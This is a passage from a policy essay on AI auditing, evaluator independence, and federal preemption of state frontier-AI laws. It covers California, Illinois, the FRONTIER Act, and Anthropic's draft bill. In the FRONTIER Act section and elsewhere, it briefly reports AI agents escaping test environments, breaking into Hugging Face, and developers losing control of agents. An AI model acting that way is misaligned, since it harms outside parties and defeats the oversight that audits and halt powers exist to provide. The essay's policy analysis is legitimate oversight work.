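Plants under the new system also cut their pollution, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. The worst polluters made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

The researchers changed several things together, so the trial cannot show how well random assignment would work without back-checks, or central payment without either. Applying its lessons to AI also raises difficulties that Gujarat did not have, because some AI audits depend on judgement. A second team can repeat a test of whether a model finds flaws in software, just as a technician can measure the smoke from a chimney again, but it cannot settle by measurement whether a developer's safety framework is "adequate".

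There are also few auditors to assign. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" in a letter opposing AB 1405, a bill to regulate auditors. Their opposition gave them an interest in saying so. But if only three organisations can competently test a model for biological risk, assigning one at random is not very different from letting the developer choose.

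An evaluator can depend on a developer without taking its money. METR, a non-profit that tests whether models can carry out long tasks on their own, needs access to unreleased models, which developers can refuse. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs", according to CalMatters. Paying evaluators centrally would not relieve that pressure unless the law also gave them a right of access.

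Charlie Bullock, one of the commentators on Anthropic's leaked federal draft, has argued for licensing auditors. If the state can revoke the licence of anyone who signs a misleading report, an auditor who signs one to please a developer could lose all its other work too. Licensing can also keep out people who lack the skills to audit, a problem industry groups say they fear.

But under licensing, a developer can still look for the most lenient licensed auditor. Auditors in Gujarat already needed the regulator's approval under the old system, and this requirement did not make them honest. The threat of losing a licence works only if someone checks auditors' reports often enough to catch the false ones.

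Some recent proposals come closer to Gujarat's reforms. In November 2026 Governor Newsom's expert panel recommended that California license auditors and consider having officials assign evaluations instead of letting AI companies hire their own evaluators. In its June 2026 policy framework, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes at length, Anthropic suggests government or pooled funding so that evaluators do not depend financially on any one developer. Under the framework, evaluators would also be generally free to publish their concerns, including any about the developer's conduct during the review. A legislature that combined these ideas would still need to pay a second team to repeat a sample of the tests.

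### California's voluntary audits

Newsom signed two laws on auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. Neither requires AI developers to undergo audits. The final text of SB 813, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), states that a company can develop and operate AI in California without one. Anyone who read only the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* would have thought that audits were now mandatory for developers in the state.

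Under AB 1405, from 1 January 2029 nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without joining a public register. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems necessary for an AI system or model to comply with state law. A firm that checked whether a developer was following its published SB 53 framework would probably have to register, but a laboratory that tested whether the developer's model could help someone make a pathogen probably would not, unless some state law made that test part of compliance.

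The law's independence standards bar registered auditors from auditing their own work and from taking on an audit if a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. Ordinary payment from the company does not count as such an interest. Auditors also may not assign anyone to an audit who, within the past 12 months, held a responsible position at the company in the area being audited. An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from accepting employment with the company for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting a job there only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor could therefore sign a favourable report and start work at the developer a few days later, provided they had not discussed the job beforehand.

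The auditor gives the report to the company it audited, and AB 1405 does not require either of them to publish it or send it to the state. The report must list the audit's limitations, including any material gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. This is a good safeguard against false assurance, but the public benefits from it only if the company chooses to release the report.

SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary tier of auditors called independent verification organisations. The state's Government Operations Agency will designate them after considering whether they can assess the risks of an AI system, employ people with enough technical expertise, and manage conflicts of interest. The company they assess may pay them at market rates, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. They must report each year to the agency and the legislature on their methods and any changes in their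 funding, but they need not report what they found in particular models.

The bill became considerably weaker in the legislature. The June 2026 version would have created a state commission to write two sets of standards, one for minimum compliance and one for systems that substantially exceeded it. Verifiers would have had to be able to confirm that a system had reached, and would maintain, an appropriate level of risk. The Chamber of Commerce reasonably objected that seven commissioners could not have the expertise to set standards for every field in which companies use AI, and the committee suggested adding staff or working groups. The final law keeps the working groups, whose members must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts, but drops the commission and both sets of standards. A verifier now has to show that it can assess risk, but the law does not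 define an acceptable level of risk.

Successive versions of the law gave companies less protection from lawsuits. In an early draft, a company sued over harm caused by its AI could have escaped liability by showing that an approved private body had certified the system. A later draft replaced this defence with a presumption that the company had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut. Under the final law, an audit to an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

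Lawyers writing for Mondaq say the exact meaning of that phrase is unclear, but think courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. They tell developers to decide whether to get one and to document the decision. The clause could also hurt a developer that ignored a serious weakness its audit found. A company that suspects it has problems therefore takes a greater legal risk with a thorough audit than with a shallow one, and it chooses the auditor. Judges might come to defer to audits as they did to the employers' structures that Lauren Edelman studied, though the final wording gives them less reason to do so than either earlier draft did.

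Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom brought forward two of their deadlines. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) moves the deadline for the criteria for verifiers from 1 January 2028 to 1 May 2027, and the deadline for opening the register of auditors from 1 January 2029 to 1 December 2027. It does not change the date when unregistered auditing becomes illegal, so auditors could work without registering for 13 months after the new register deadline. In the order, Newsom also asked experts to consider placing verifiers inside the laboratories of all large frontier developers and having them check the safety documents that developers must file under SB 53.

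It made sense for both laws to regulate auditors before audits were required. By July 2026 California's legislators had repeatedly proposed compulsory AI audits, in bills on frontier models, health care and chatbots for children, but had failed to enact any of them. Industry groups objected that there were no qualified auditors and no standards for them to apply. Building up a profession of auditors removes that objection and may make the next bill easier to pass.

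Whether these laws are safety-washing, as defined here, depends heavily on what people believe they do. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, told CBS News that "we cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework". The laws still let a developer assess itself. If it chooses to bring in an outside auditor, it may pay the auditor and keep the findings private. The laws are modest and honest if they are described as preparation for compulsory audits, but the CBS headline offers assurance about audits that may never take place. The governor's panel recommended compulsory testing within ten weeks of the signing, which supports the more generous description.

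### Illinois's compulsory audits

From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an outside auditor every year and provide all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explains any material deviations, assesses the developer's internal controls, and describes the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest. The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency can obtain the report, and the developer must publish a summary.

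This improves on California's laws because a careless developer can't avoid an audit by declining to buy one. For example, an auditor with access to test records could have found out how often a developer had lost control of its agents, information that California's Attorney General had to subpoena.

The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as factories did in Gujarat before the trial. The law requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which hardly exist for frontier AI. The audit mainly measures compliance, so a developer with a vague framework could pass easily. Readers of the published summary might then conclude that the model was safe.

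| | California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Illinois's SB 315 | Proposals by Newsom's panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a large developer undergo an audit? | No | Yes, every year from 2028 | Yes, during training, development and deployment |
| Who chooses the auditor? | The developer | The developer | Possibly the state |
| Who receives the findings? | The developer | The developer, two state agencies, and the public in summary | State regulators, without redactions |
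| What can officials do about a dangerous model? | Nothing under these laws | Seek civil penalties if the developer broke the law | Enforce safety standards, and order a shutdown in an emergency |

The panel's proposals come closest to attaching consequences to test results. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials could order a developer to halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans would lose control of it. The order would take effect immediately, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. The legislature has not enacted these proposals, and a worrying test result often would not show that a catastrophe was imminent. In those cases, the proposed safety standards would matter more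 than the power to shut a model down.

In another experiment in Gujarat, the same economists helped the regulator double its rate of inspections at some plants. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports that those plants improved their compliance only slightly. The regulator had to choose the extra inspections at random, and they found fewer extreme violators than inspections that officials chose using their own judgement. Moderate violators had little to fear from an inspection because the regulator seldom punished them severely. More frequent AI audits would probably have a similarly small effect if developers expected a moderately bad report to have no consequences.

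### The case against evaluations

Some critics think testing models does too little good and also does harm. In March 2026 an adviser to ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligent AI, published *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping AI corporations*. The adviser criticises METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which test advanced models and publish some of their findings, and thinks these organisations should receive no further investment and perhaps should stop work.

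Apollo's published account of how its work was supposed to reduce risk assumed that regulations would require independent audits, and would require action when an audit found something worrying. The adviser replied that no such regulations existed, and that as far as he or she knew, no company had ever had to block, delay or restrict a model because of an outside evaluation. On this view, evaluators rely on other people to pass the laws that would make their work useful, while drawing money and talented staff away from the effort to pass them.

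Readers disputed this in the discussion under the post. One listed laws in the European Union, New York, Texas, California and South Korea, and thought that evaluators had helped get such laws passed. Several of these are weak examples, including California's SB 53, which requires no outside audit. Another reader cited the European code of practice, which is a better answer. Its safety chapter calls for external evaluation of the most capable models, with exceptions, including for a company that cannot find a qualified evaluator.

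Events since March have further weakened the adviser's claim. In August the European Commission gained the power to make a developer reduce a serious risk, and Illinois will require yearly audits. The US Commerce Department also delayed two of Anthropic's models because of their hacking abilities, but this supports the case for outside evaluators only if their findings helped cause the delay. The adviser is still right that no statute in the United States requires anyone to stop a release because an independent test went badly.

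Other readers argued that evaluators have to come before the laws, because a legislature can more easily require a test that somebody already knows how to run. Without one, it would have to create a powerful agency and hope that the agency worked out the details. California's experience supports them, since industry groups cited the lack of auditors in arguing against required audits. The claim that evaluation draws resources away from lawmaking is harder to assess, because the post gives no estimate of how much money or effort would otherwise have gone to campaigning for laws, and some evaluators might have worked for developers instead.

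The adviser also objects to where evaluators place the burden of proof. In 2023 leading AI researchers warned publicly that the technology could cause human extinction, though they disagreed about how likely this was and how to prevent it. The adviser thinks that under such disagreement a company should have to prove that its research will not kill everyone. Evaluators instead let the company continue until somebody else shows that a particular model is dangerous, even though AISI says its goal is not to designate any system as "safe".

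One reader answered that in common-law countries the burden does lie with the public, because an activity is legal until legislators regulate it. The reader compared AI with medicines, which American companies could once sell without proving anything. Officials gradually gained the power to demand proof of safety and effectiveness. The most decisive step came in 1962, after a disaster, and built on earlier, weaker laws.

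This reply explains how to get a strict law, but the adviser was asking what the law should require. Its advocates have to persuade legislators, but the law can still require companies to prove their products safe, as American drug law does. The harder problem is that no available test could provide that proof. A drug trial can compare patients who took a medicine with patients who did not, while research on benchmarks suggests that good test results are weak evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere. A law that required proof of safety before training would therefore amount to a ban for now. The adviser favours a ban on superintelligence and would accept that result. A legislator who wants development to continue under supervision has to settle for a weaker standard, and should tell voters so.

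Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, moved some way towards the adviser's position in June 2026. He wrote that frontier models, like aircraft, should undergo compulsory testing by a qualified third party, and that the government should block or reverse a release that does not meet high safety standards. Developers would then at least have to pass a test before selling a model. In November, Newsom's panel recommended a limit that would not depend on testing each model. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its successor without human input.

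Another reader worried that accurate test results can still give false assurance. An evaluator may correctly tell a politician that a certain model cannot yet cause a certain catastrophe, and still leave the politician less concerned than he should be. Evaluators can reduce this problem by reporting what they could not test and how quickly models are approaching the danger.

Finally, the adviser objects that evaluators depend on the companies they evaluate. Developers decide who gets access to a model, when, and under what confidentiality terms. METR's chief executive had acknowledged in an interview that its early work was not meaningful oversight, partly because confidentiality agreements left it without formal permission to raise an alarm. The adviser reports that insiders said they could not criticise AI companies publicly without losing access. The post also lists senior staff at METR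 and AISI who used to work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and two founders of Apollo who left for an AI start-up.

Readers were most critical of the passages about people's careers and friendships. The post mentions that the head of safety at AISI's American counterpart once shared a house with Anthropic's chief executive. One reader pointed out that this was nine years earlier and called the mention innuendo. Another said that financial regulators also hire from banks, because few other people understand the business, and that critics should judge evaluators by what they do. The adviser replied that shared backgrounds make shared blind spots more likely even if nobody acts in bad faith. That seems right, but a rule that excluded everyone who had worked at a frontier developer would exclude many of the people who can tell when a test is bad.

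The point about access is much stronger, and Saurous's testimony seven months later supports it. It applies even to AISI, which is a publicly funded part of the British government. The post treats this dependence on developers as a reason to stop funding evaluations. In the Gujarat trial, however, auditors became more truthful when someone other than the plants assigned and paid them, and the plants became cleaner, which suggests a different response. An equivalent law for AI would require developers to admit evaluators they had not chosen and could not dismiss, and would let those evaluators report directly to officials. Illinois has given auditors a right to the materials they need, but it still lets the developer choose the auditor.

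## Rules that displace stronger ones

Federal law in the United States overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from legislating on a subject at all. A federal law on frontier AI could therefore contain useful safeguards and still raise the risk of catastrophe if it removed better state ones. In Illinois, for example, an auditor will have a right to a large developer's records from 2028, unless Congress removes that right first.

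How much state law a federal law displaces depends on its preemption clause. A ceiling bars states from requiring more of developers than Congress does, while a floor displaces only weaker state laws. A federal law can also limit what judges may order or whom victims may sue. Any law, even one without a preemption clause, may lead legislators elsewhere to believe that someone else has dealt with the problem.

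### Choosing a baseline

Suppose, with invented figures, that catastrophic risk would be 100 without any law. Current state laws reduce it to 97, a proposed federal law would reduce it to 95, and a stronger state law that might pass next year would reduce it to 92.

The federal law cuts risk by 5 points compared with no law, and by 2 compared with present law. But if it sets a ceiling and so blocks the stronger state law, it leaves risk 3 points higher than it would have been. Usually nobody knows whether the stronger law will pass, so its probability, *p*, matters:

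*expected risk without the federal law = 97 − 5p*

This equals 95 when *p* is 0.4. Someone who puts the chance of a stronger state law below 40% should support the federal ceiling, and someone who puts it above 40% should oppose it, even if the two people agree about everything in both texts.

A federal floor would still allow the stronger state law to pass, so it can do harm only by making legislators complacent. If the chance of the stronger law passing was 60% before Congress acted and fell below a third afterwards, expected risk would be higher with the floor than without it.

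Some proposals fail on every baseline, such as the ten-year ban on state AI regulation that House Republicans passed in 2025, which offered no federal safeguards in return. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that a ban without a federal plan would bring "the worst of both worlds", according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

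The 2026 bills contain safeguards, so judging them depends on which law they are compared with, and even current law is less certain than it looks. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on lawsuits against it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In Utah, a Republican's frontier AI bill died in the Senate after the White House wrote to the majority leader that it was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Supporters of federal legislation can reasonably argue that state laws may not last. But Alan Butler, who directs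 the privacy group EPIC, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate them, and the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois are still on the books.

No one can be sure what laws will pass next year, but stricter ones look more likely than they did in the summer. Governor Newsom's expert panel has recommended much stricter rules for California. The Utah bill's author has won a seat in the state Senate and plans to reintroduce the bill. Democrats will control the US House from January. A ceiling that looked like a fair trade in June could therefore be a bad one by December, even if its text stays the same.

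### The June draft

The White House proposed the weakest version of a national standard. Its March 2026 legislative framework would have Congress override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" and would rely on existing regulators and industry-led standards instead of creating a new federal body to write AI rules (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*).

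On 4 June, House members Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a more demanding proposal, a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described it as focused mainly on model safety and effects on workers. The draft would have placed transparency and audit duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In return, it would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026), who works at the Institute for Law & AI, judged it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but net-negative as written because its preemption was so sweeping. Bullock wanted Congress to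 fix the draft and pass it.

In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, Trahan said in her defence that she would accept preemption only in exchange for "the strongest possible federal standard". She said preemption without a meaningful federal standard was simply a moratorium. States would keep full authority over how people deploy and use AI, and the common law and consumer protection law would survive. If the bill passed in 2026, preemption would expire in December 2029, and she hoped the expiry would force Congress to check whether its policy was working.

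An expiry date limits the damage from a bad trade, but in this draft the transparency and audit duties would also have expired after three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. If Congress had not acted by then, the states would have regained their powers, but the draft's federal safeguards would have ended.

The draft's line between development and deployment was a bigger problem. It suits hiring software, which causes harm when an employer uses it. But a frontier model can escape during training, testing or internal use, and the draft would have barred states from regulating those stages. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the language could override all three state frontier laws. Within two weeks, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the freeze. Representative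 Ted Lieu and the other chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft could not even serve as a basis for productive dialogue.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan split their draft into eleven bills. They introduced the one about catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat who supported both versions, said in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* that the act offered clear and uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork".

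The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is stronger than California's SB 53 on several points. It would give a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting when the developer had reason to believe that one had occurred. Theft of a frontier model's weights and loss of control of a model would both count, whether or not anyone was hurt. The bill doesn't define "loss of control", but it would be hard to argue that agents are under control when they leave their test environment and attack another company.

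A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would also have to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days. SB 53 has no equivalent requirement. Fines could reach $1 million per day of a violation, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a verifier licensed by Commerce. The verifier would report at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time, on whether the developer's safeguards were adequate. Illinois's auditors mainly check compliance, which is much easier to assess than adequacy.

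But "adequate" in this bill means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a company that expects its model to cure cancer could justify a lot of danger. The developer would choose its own verifier. Commerce would have to write rules on when a developer must carry out the corrections its verifier recommends, and an unwilling department could leave that duty weak. Commerce could raise the computing threshold that decides which models the law covers, but could not lower it. If better methods let a company build a dangerous model with less computation, only Congress could extend the law to it.

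The bill also reduces the liability of licensed verifiers. Nobody could sue a verifier over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury that resulted from wilful misconduct, which a victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A careless verifier would pay nothing. The drafters had a practical reason, since few organisations would sign an opinion about catastrophic risk if one mistake could bankrupt them. But fear of lawsuits helps keep auditors careful, and the bill would have to rely mainly on the threat of losing a licence instead.

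The bill goes furthest beyond state law in its power to halt a model. If the Secretary of Commerce found that a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, he could suspend its development, release or internal use by an order that took effect as soon as the developer received it. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only on a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

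The preemption clause is narrower than June's. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers about catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The summary names California's, New York's and Illinois's frontier laws as targets, although the word "new" might suggest that laws already in force would survive. Laws that apply to everybody would remain, so California could still bring its unfair-competition and public-nuisance lawsuit against OpenAI. The clause would block the 48-hour reporting deadline from Newsom's panel, but arguably not the shutdown power the panel proposed, because that power doesn't involve disclosure, audits or reporting.

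Developers would have a year after enactment before they had to publish a framework or undergo an audit, and the largest would have at least a year after Commerce licensed the first available verifier. The summary gives no separate starting date for preemption. If preemption began at enactment, SB 53's framework duties would lapse up to a year before the federal ones replaced them. Congress could prevent this by adding a sentence that delays preemption until the federal duties apply.

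The summary gives no expiry date for preemption either. Yet in December Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, was still attacking a three-year preemption provision. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). If the narrower clause is permanent, the sponsors have let the states regulate some subjects again but preempted the others permanently.

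### What Anthropic proposed

Politico published details of Anthropic's draft bill, the AEGIS Act, on 16 October. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, developers would have to publish safety frameworks and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers, and report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department. Evaluators registered with the department would periodically assess the developers and their models. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that the bill was an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals in Congress.

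| | State law now (California and Illinois) | FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July | AEGIS draft, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | None compulsory in California; yearly in Illinois from 2028 | Yearly audits, plus a licensed verifier for the largest developers | Registered evaluators who work on a continuing basis |
| Rulemaking | No California official can set safety standards | Commerce sets minimum requirements for frameworks | Almost none |
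| Power to halt a model | None in SB 53 or SB 315; courts can issue orders under general law | Commerce orders a halt, then defends it | Commerce must first persuade a federal judge |
| Incident reports | California: 15 days, usually only after an injury. Illinois: 72 hours | 72 hours, including loss of control without injury | Include escapes in which a model gains access to outside systems |
| Preemption | Does not apply | Transparency, audits and incident reporting | The same subjects and, on one reading, state orders that suspend a model |
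| Expiry of preemption | Does not apply | None in the sponsors' summary | None reported |

Bullock gave the draft a mixed review, though press reports mostly quoted his praise. He credited Anthropic with proposing a "pretty reasonable" bill, which no other frontier developer had done, and preferred its provisions on auditors' access to information to FRONTIER's. But he found the rulemaking "almost nonexistent" and the shutdown power significantly weaker, and he called it "kind of wild" that the draft did not license auditors, according to a collection of reactions by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Bullock argued that politics had moved towards safety since July, so a new bill in October should have gone further than FRONTIER.

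He was comparing the draft mainly with another bill. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who has worked on state AI bills for the advocacy group Encode, compared it with existing law and wrote that passing the draft would leave people less protected from catastrophic risks.

### Testing Calvin's claim

Calvin found the combination of two provisions infuriating, because one would stop states from halting a dangerous model and the other would make it very hard for the federal government to halt one. His conclusion follows only if the states' present power has some value and the draft's other safeguards do not make up for its loss. He did not argue for either condition at length.

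Calvin read the draft as removing state courts' general powers to restrain defendants. He thought one clause was meant to stop states from enforcing laws or court orders that suspend a model's development, release or internal use. Politico's account mentions preemption only of rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. Anthropic's Anthony Cimino replied that the draft preserved the states' common law on liability and that ambiguous language favoured the states. But preserving an injured person's right to compensation does not necessarily preserve a court's power to prevent the injury. Cimino also promised to make clearer that states could regulate a laboratory's capacity to shut down a model, which suggests that Calvin had found a real problem in the text, or at least a serious ambiguity.

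Nobody disputes that the federal power would be hard to use. The danger would have to be foreseeable, imminent and as large as SB 53's threshold for catastrophe. On Calvin's reading, Commerce would also have to show in detail why no alternative would prevent the harm, and the judge would not have to defer to Commerce's findings but would have to consider how a halt would hurt the developer.

It is less obvious whether this is harder than under present law, because Congress has never passed a law for the purpose. In June the US government made Anthropic suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The Commerce Department had to rely on an export law. Cimino says the draft would leave export controls and other national security powers alone. If he is right, Commerce would keep the power it has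 used and gain another. But if a court decided that the new procedure was the only one permitted, the government would lose the one method that has worked.

No state has yet stopped a model. Eight states have asked a court to bar OpenAI from testing advanced models until adequate safeguards exist, as thezvi noted, and California wants an order that would change how the company works. No court has granted either request. A state judge would have little technical help, and OpenAI would certainly appeal an order that stopped its research. The power to stop a model through the courts may therefore achieve little, but it would be odd to abolish it while judges are considering whether to use it for the first time. On Calvin's reading, the draft would end the eight states' request.

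The remaining premise, that the displaced state laws are stronger, is the weakest. The draft would require a developer to report a model that broke out of its containment and gained access to outside systems, which SB 53 usually does not require if nobody is hurt. It would let a judge halt internal use as well as release. Its evaluators would also work continuously, whereas Illinois requires an audit once a year. But Alex Bores, who wrote New York's law, said the draft was weaker than existing state laws in some areas, including reporting deadlines, internal use and the types of risk covered. He seems to be right about the types of risk. According to published accounts, the draft's power to halt a model covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and escapes from control, whereas SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

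Calvin is probably right that the October draft would have made a dangerous model harder to stop. He has not shown that it would have made catastrophe more likely overall, because better information might lead a developer to stop voluntarily, and a national rule would not depend on which states the administration manages to intimidate. The draft is much worse than the law California may pass in 2027. It would have blocked the panel's proposals on auditing and incident reporting, and perhaps the shutdown power as well, while giving federal officials little power to write anything similar.

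### Anthropic's defence

Cimino argued that preemption is common in American safety law, citing nuclear power and high-risk medical devices. Anthropic insisted on a very strong federal standard in return for preemption and wanted any preemption to be narrow, "even scalpel-like". Cimino added that some members of Congress will not vote for a bill unless it restrains regulation somewhere. On this view, a draft without preemption would be purer but would protect nobody, because it would not pass.

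He also defended the role of the judge. The power to halt a model is large, and a government could abuse it. Anthropic has reason to worry about this, because the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February, four months before forcing the suspension of its models. Bullock criticized the result but agreed that someone who took safety seriously might weaken the rulemaking and shutdown powers if they did not trust the executive branch, because those are the provisions a hostile president could most easily use against one company.

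Mowshowitz accepted that abuse was a real danger, but thought the government should be able to stop an escaped model first and argue afterwards, because the model could do irreversible damage while lawyers prepare their case. He noted that even workplace safety law lets officials obtain a temporary court order without notice to the employer. FRONTIER takes roughly this approach, but limits how long an order lasts and requires the Secretary to justify it. That seems a better answer to abuse than a standard of proof that officials could meet only when it was too late. Even so, 45 days is a long time for a company to wait if the order was spiteful.

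Cimino said that Anthropic had taken the casualty and damage thresholds directly from California law. That is true of the numbers, but SB 53 does not use them to decide when officials may halt a model. If a halt power depends on them, the government must wait for an imminent threat of that size before it can go to court. Both bills have this fault, because FRONTIER uses the same figures for its emergency orders. Cimino conceded that it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds.

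Finally, he said Anthropic was still working on the text. It was examining stricter duties to report incidents and ways to stop developers from seeking out lenient evaluators, and it would explore how a government might adjust the pace of the whole industry.

The criticism hardest for Anthropic to answer is that the bill failed the company's own standard for preempting state law. In a policy framework published in June, Anthropic said that Congress should not preempt state law unless it enacted a rigorous federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Bores compared the bill with the framework and found the bill weaker. In an essay published alongside the framework, Amodei also wrote that it was time to move beyond transparency to more serious and binding regulation, and he listed SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and SB 315 among the laws Anthropic had helped to pass.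 The October draft would have overridden most of what those laws require.

This does not prove bad faith, because companies often open a negotiation by asking for less than they want, and an opening text can improve. But a company that says its own technology may be catastrophic doesn't need to concede points before the other side asks, and the draft gave offices that wanted weak rules a text with a safety company's name on it. The draft only partly fits the definition of safety-washing, because it never became law and it reassured few of the people who read it.

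### The outline of 30 November

Six weeks later Amodei changed the company's public position on preemption. Under his outline for legislation, federal law would set minimum requirements and states could adopt stricter ones, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report. Companies would remain liable for harm they cause even if they complied with every rule. If legislators write this outline into a bill, it would remove the main ground of Calvin's complaint about the states.

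The outline's safeguards are also stronger. Besides assessing risk before training and internal use, developers would have to undergo tests by government agencies or licensed third parties, and the government could block unsafe models. Evaluators inside the company would have the same kind of access as employees. For 60 to 90 days, no one could use a particularly capable new model to help build its successors. Officials could stop training or deployment if a model's abilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. The October draft let Commerce ask a judge to act against an imminent catastrophe, whereas the outline would let the government act because safety work had fallen behind, which might be months earlier.

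Anthropic says that it already does some of this, and that it has delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment. But it plans to try a waiting period of only 14 days, far shorter than Amodei wants the law to require. He can fairly answer that a company that waited three months alone would lose ground to rivals that did not wait, which is also an argument for binding all of them by law.

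Amodei still rejects a pause or a ban as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Safety experts quoted by Common Dreams said his plan would fail to stop the most dangerous advances, and Representative Greg Casar repeated his call for a ban. The plan is a blog post of about 4,000 words, and the October episode showed how much can change when Anthropic turns its principles into statutory language. The next bill Anthropic supports will therefore be a better test of its position than the plan.

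Trahan had moved in the same direction eleven days before him. On 19 November she released a new summary of the FRONTIER Act that replaced its ceiling with "floor preemption", though she had not released the full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The bill would now leave more protective state laws in place. In under six months the sponsors had gone from proposing to freeze almost all state law on how companies build models, to displacing state law on three subjects, to displacing only weaker state laws. Critics who refused the first version got a better one, but there was still no federal law in early December.

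Under a floor, somebody has to decide which law is more protective. Sometimes this is easy. FRONTIER is stricter than SB 53 because it requires reports within 72 hours rather than 15 days and does not require an injury. But suppose a state required reports within 48 hours, and only for incidents that injured someone. Its deadline would be stricter than FRONTIER's but its definition narrower, and a developer could sue to escape whichever part it disliked. Congress could reduce such disputes by requiring that laws be compared duty by duty, or that developers obey both laws unless that is impossible.

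### The White House Accord

A voluntary agreement cannot override a law, so it can displace one only through politics. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety.

If companies keep these promises, the accord could bring in outside auditors before any state law requires them. A public promise can also have some legal force, since California is suing OpenAI under ordinary state law, alleging that the company's safety promises are deceptive. A signatory that ignored the accord might face a similar lawsuit, unless Congress had abolished that kind of claim.

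But the accord contains no penalty, and a company can leave when a promise becomes expensive. Amodei, who signed it, welcomed it but still argued for legislation because one company abandoning its voluntary commitments would, he said, be enough to endanger the public. It is hard to tell whether the accord has weakened support for a law. Trump has warned that strict rules could slow American progress, and he can now point to the accord as an alternative. Yet within two months of the signing, Newsom's panel had proposed much stronger rules and Trahan had strengthened her bill, so the accord has not obviously reduced the pressure for legislation much so far. It would count as safety-washing if officials presented it as a reason for Congress and the states to stop legislating.

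### Safety as an argument against regulation

Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge give a more general account of this kind of displacement in *Anti-Regulatory AI*. They describe two ways in which techniques that companies present as protective can also influence the law.

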